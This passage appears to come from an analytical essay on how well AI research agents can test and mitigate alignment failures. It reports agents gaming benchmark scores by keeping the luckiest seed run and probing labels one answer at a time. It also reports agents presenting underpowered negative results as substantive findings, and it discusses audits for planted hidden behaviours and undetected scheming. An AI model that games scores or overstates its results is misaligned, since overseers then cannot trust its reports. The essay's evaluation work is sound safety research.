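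The agents also raised their scores in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On mathematics problems, one chose the most common answer. Such shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the harder questions the team had set aside to test generalisation. That test was not severe, because a method that had learned only a shortcut would have passed it. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

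Chen and colleagues built more of these checks into their August study of ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten, from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The researchers submitted an idea once without seeing a score, while the agents could keep trying and report their best score. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The result is good evidence that agents can search faster than people when they have a clear score, but weak evidence that they have better ideas.

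The tests on unseen material are more informative. The methods still worked on the benchmark that the agents never saw, but the team then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test. For this they used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every behaviour and conversation length, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents improved a method against only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

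In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so this is weaker evidence than the results on unseen tests.

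Chen and colleagues cite the sceptical case and argue that their work largely avoids it, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. They are right about the methods, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure what matters. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and the paper's title accordingly refers to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures". The title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "Well-characterized" and adds "Reliably".

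### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions without a score to guide their work. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. This test is close to the second kind of practice task that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, since the answer exists but the agent can't look it up.

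The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small hand-built or generated datasets, found nothing, and presented these underpowered negative results as substantive findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

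The agents rejected their own hypotheses, so this is not confirmation in the usual sense. In safety research it could easily become confirmation, because developers often hope to find no sign of deception.

AI reviewers read the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a similar pattern across the field, in which agents check that an experiment ran and that a metric changed, but rarely check that the comparison was free of confounds.

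Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they don't seem to be specific to one model. Together with the results on scored problems, this supports the sceptics' central claim that agents do well when a computer can mark the answer and poorly when someone has to judge what would count as an answer.

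### Safety claims in order of difficulty

Gupta and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need. A claim about what a model does needs measurements, a claim about the effects of its behaviour needs tests in realistic settings, and a claim about causes needs experiments that rule out other explanations. Researchers can similarly sort the claims in a safety assessment by how severely each can be tested now.

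| Claim | How severely it can be tested now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| "The trained model scores higher on this benchmark." | Very severely | Noise and selection, which one retest on new questions largely removes |
| "The method reduces outright lies on unfamiliar prompts." | Severely, with a hidden test used once | Errors by the scoring model |
| "The method also works on other tasks and larger models." | Severely, but only for the tasks and models tried | Methods that depend on one dataset |
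| "The model lies less because it is more honest." | Moderately | Someone has to think of the rival explanations |
| "The model has none of the hidden behaviours we know how to plant." | Weakly, with a severity of 0.58 at best in AuditBench | Agents that miss the behaviour or misread the evidence |
| "The model is not scheming." | To an unknown degree | No measured detection rate for scheming that arises by itself |
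| "This model is safe." | Not as a single claim | Nobody can list all the ways in which it could be false |

The sceptical case is right about the claims at the bottom of this table but gives little reason to doubt that those at the top can be severely tested. An assistant that leans towards its user's hypothesis can do the most damage in the lower rows, where no retest would expose the bias. It can also do damage by describing a result that supports a claim in the second row as if it supported the claim in the last.

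Better tests can make it possible to test some claims more severely. Planting more kinds of flaw, and using more training methods to plant them, would make an audit that finds nothing more informative. Rare behaviour is harder to test for. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day could fail 30,000 times a day, assuming the tests resemble real use. Chen and colleagues add that new kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark yet, and that some may appear only in tasks that last for days.

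A developer can therefore support the claim "this model is safe" only by supporting narrower claims and arguing that together they cover what matters. Making that argument is a fuzzy task in Bowkis and colleagues' sense. Reviewers could judge the argument more easily if the assessment listed the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, because they could then see when several passed tests depend on the same assumption.
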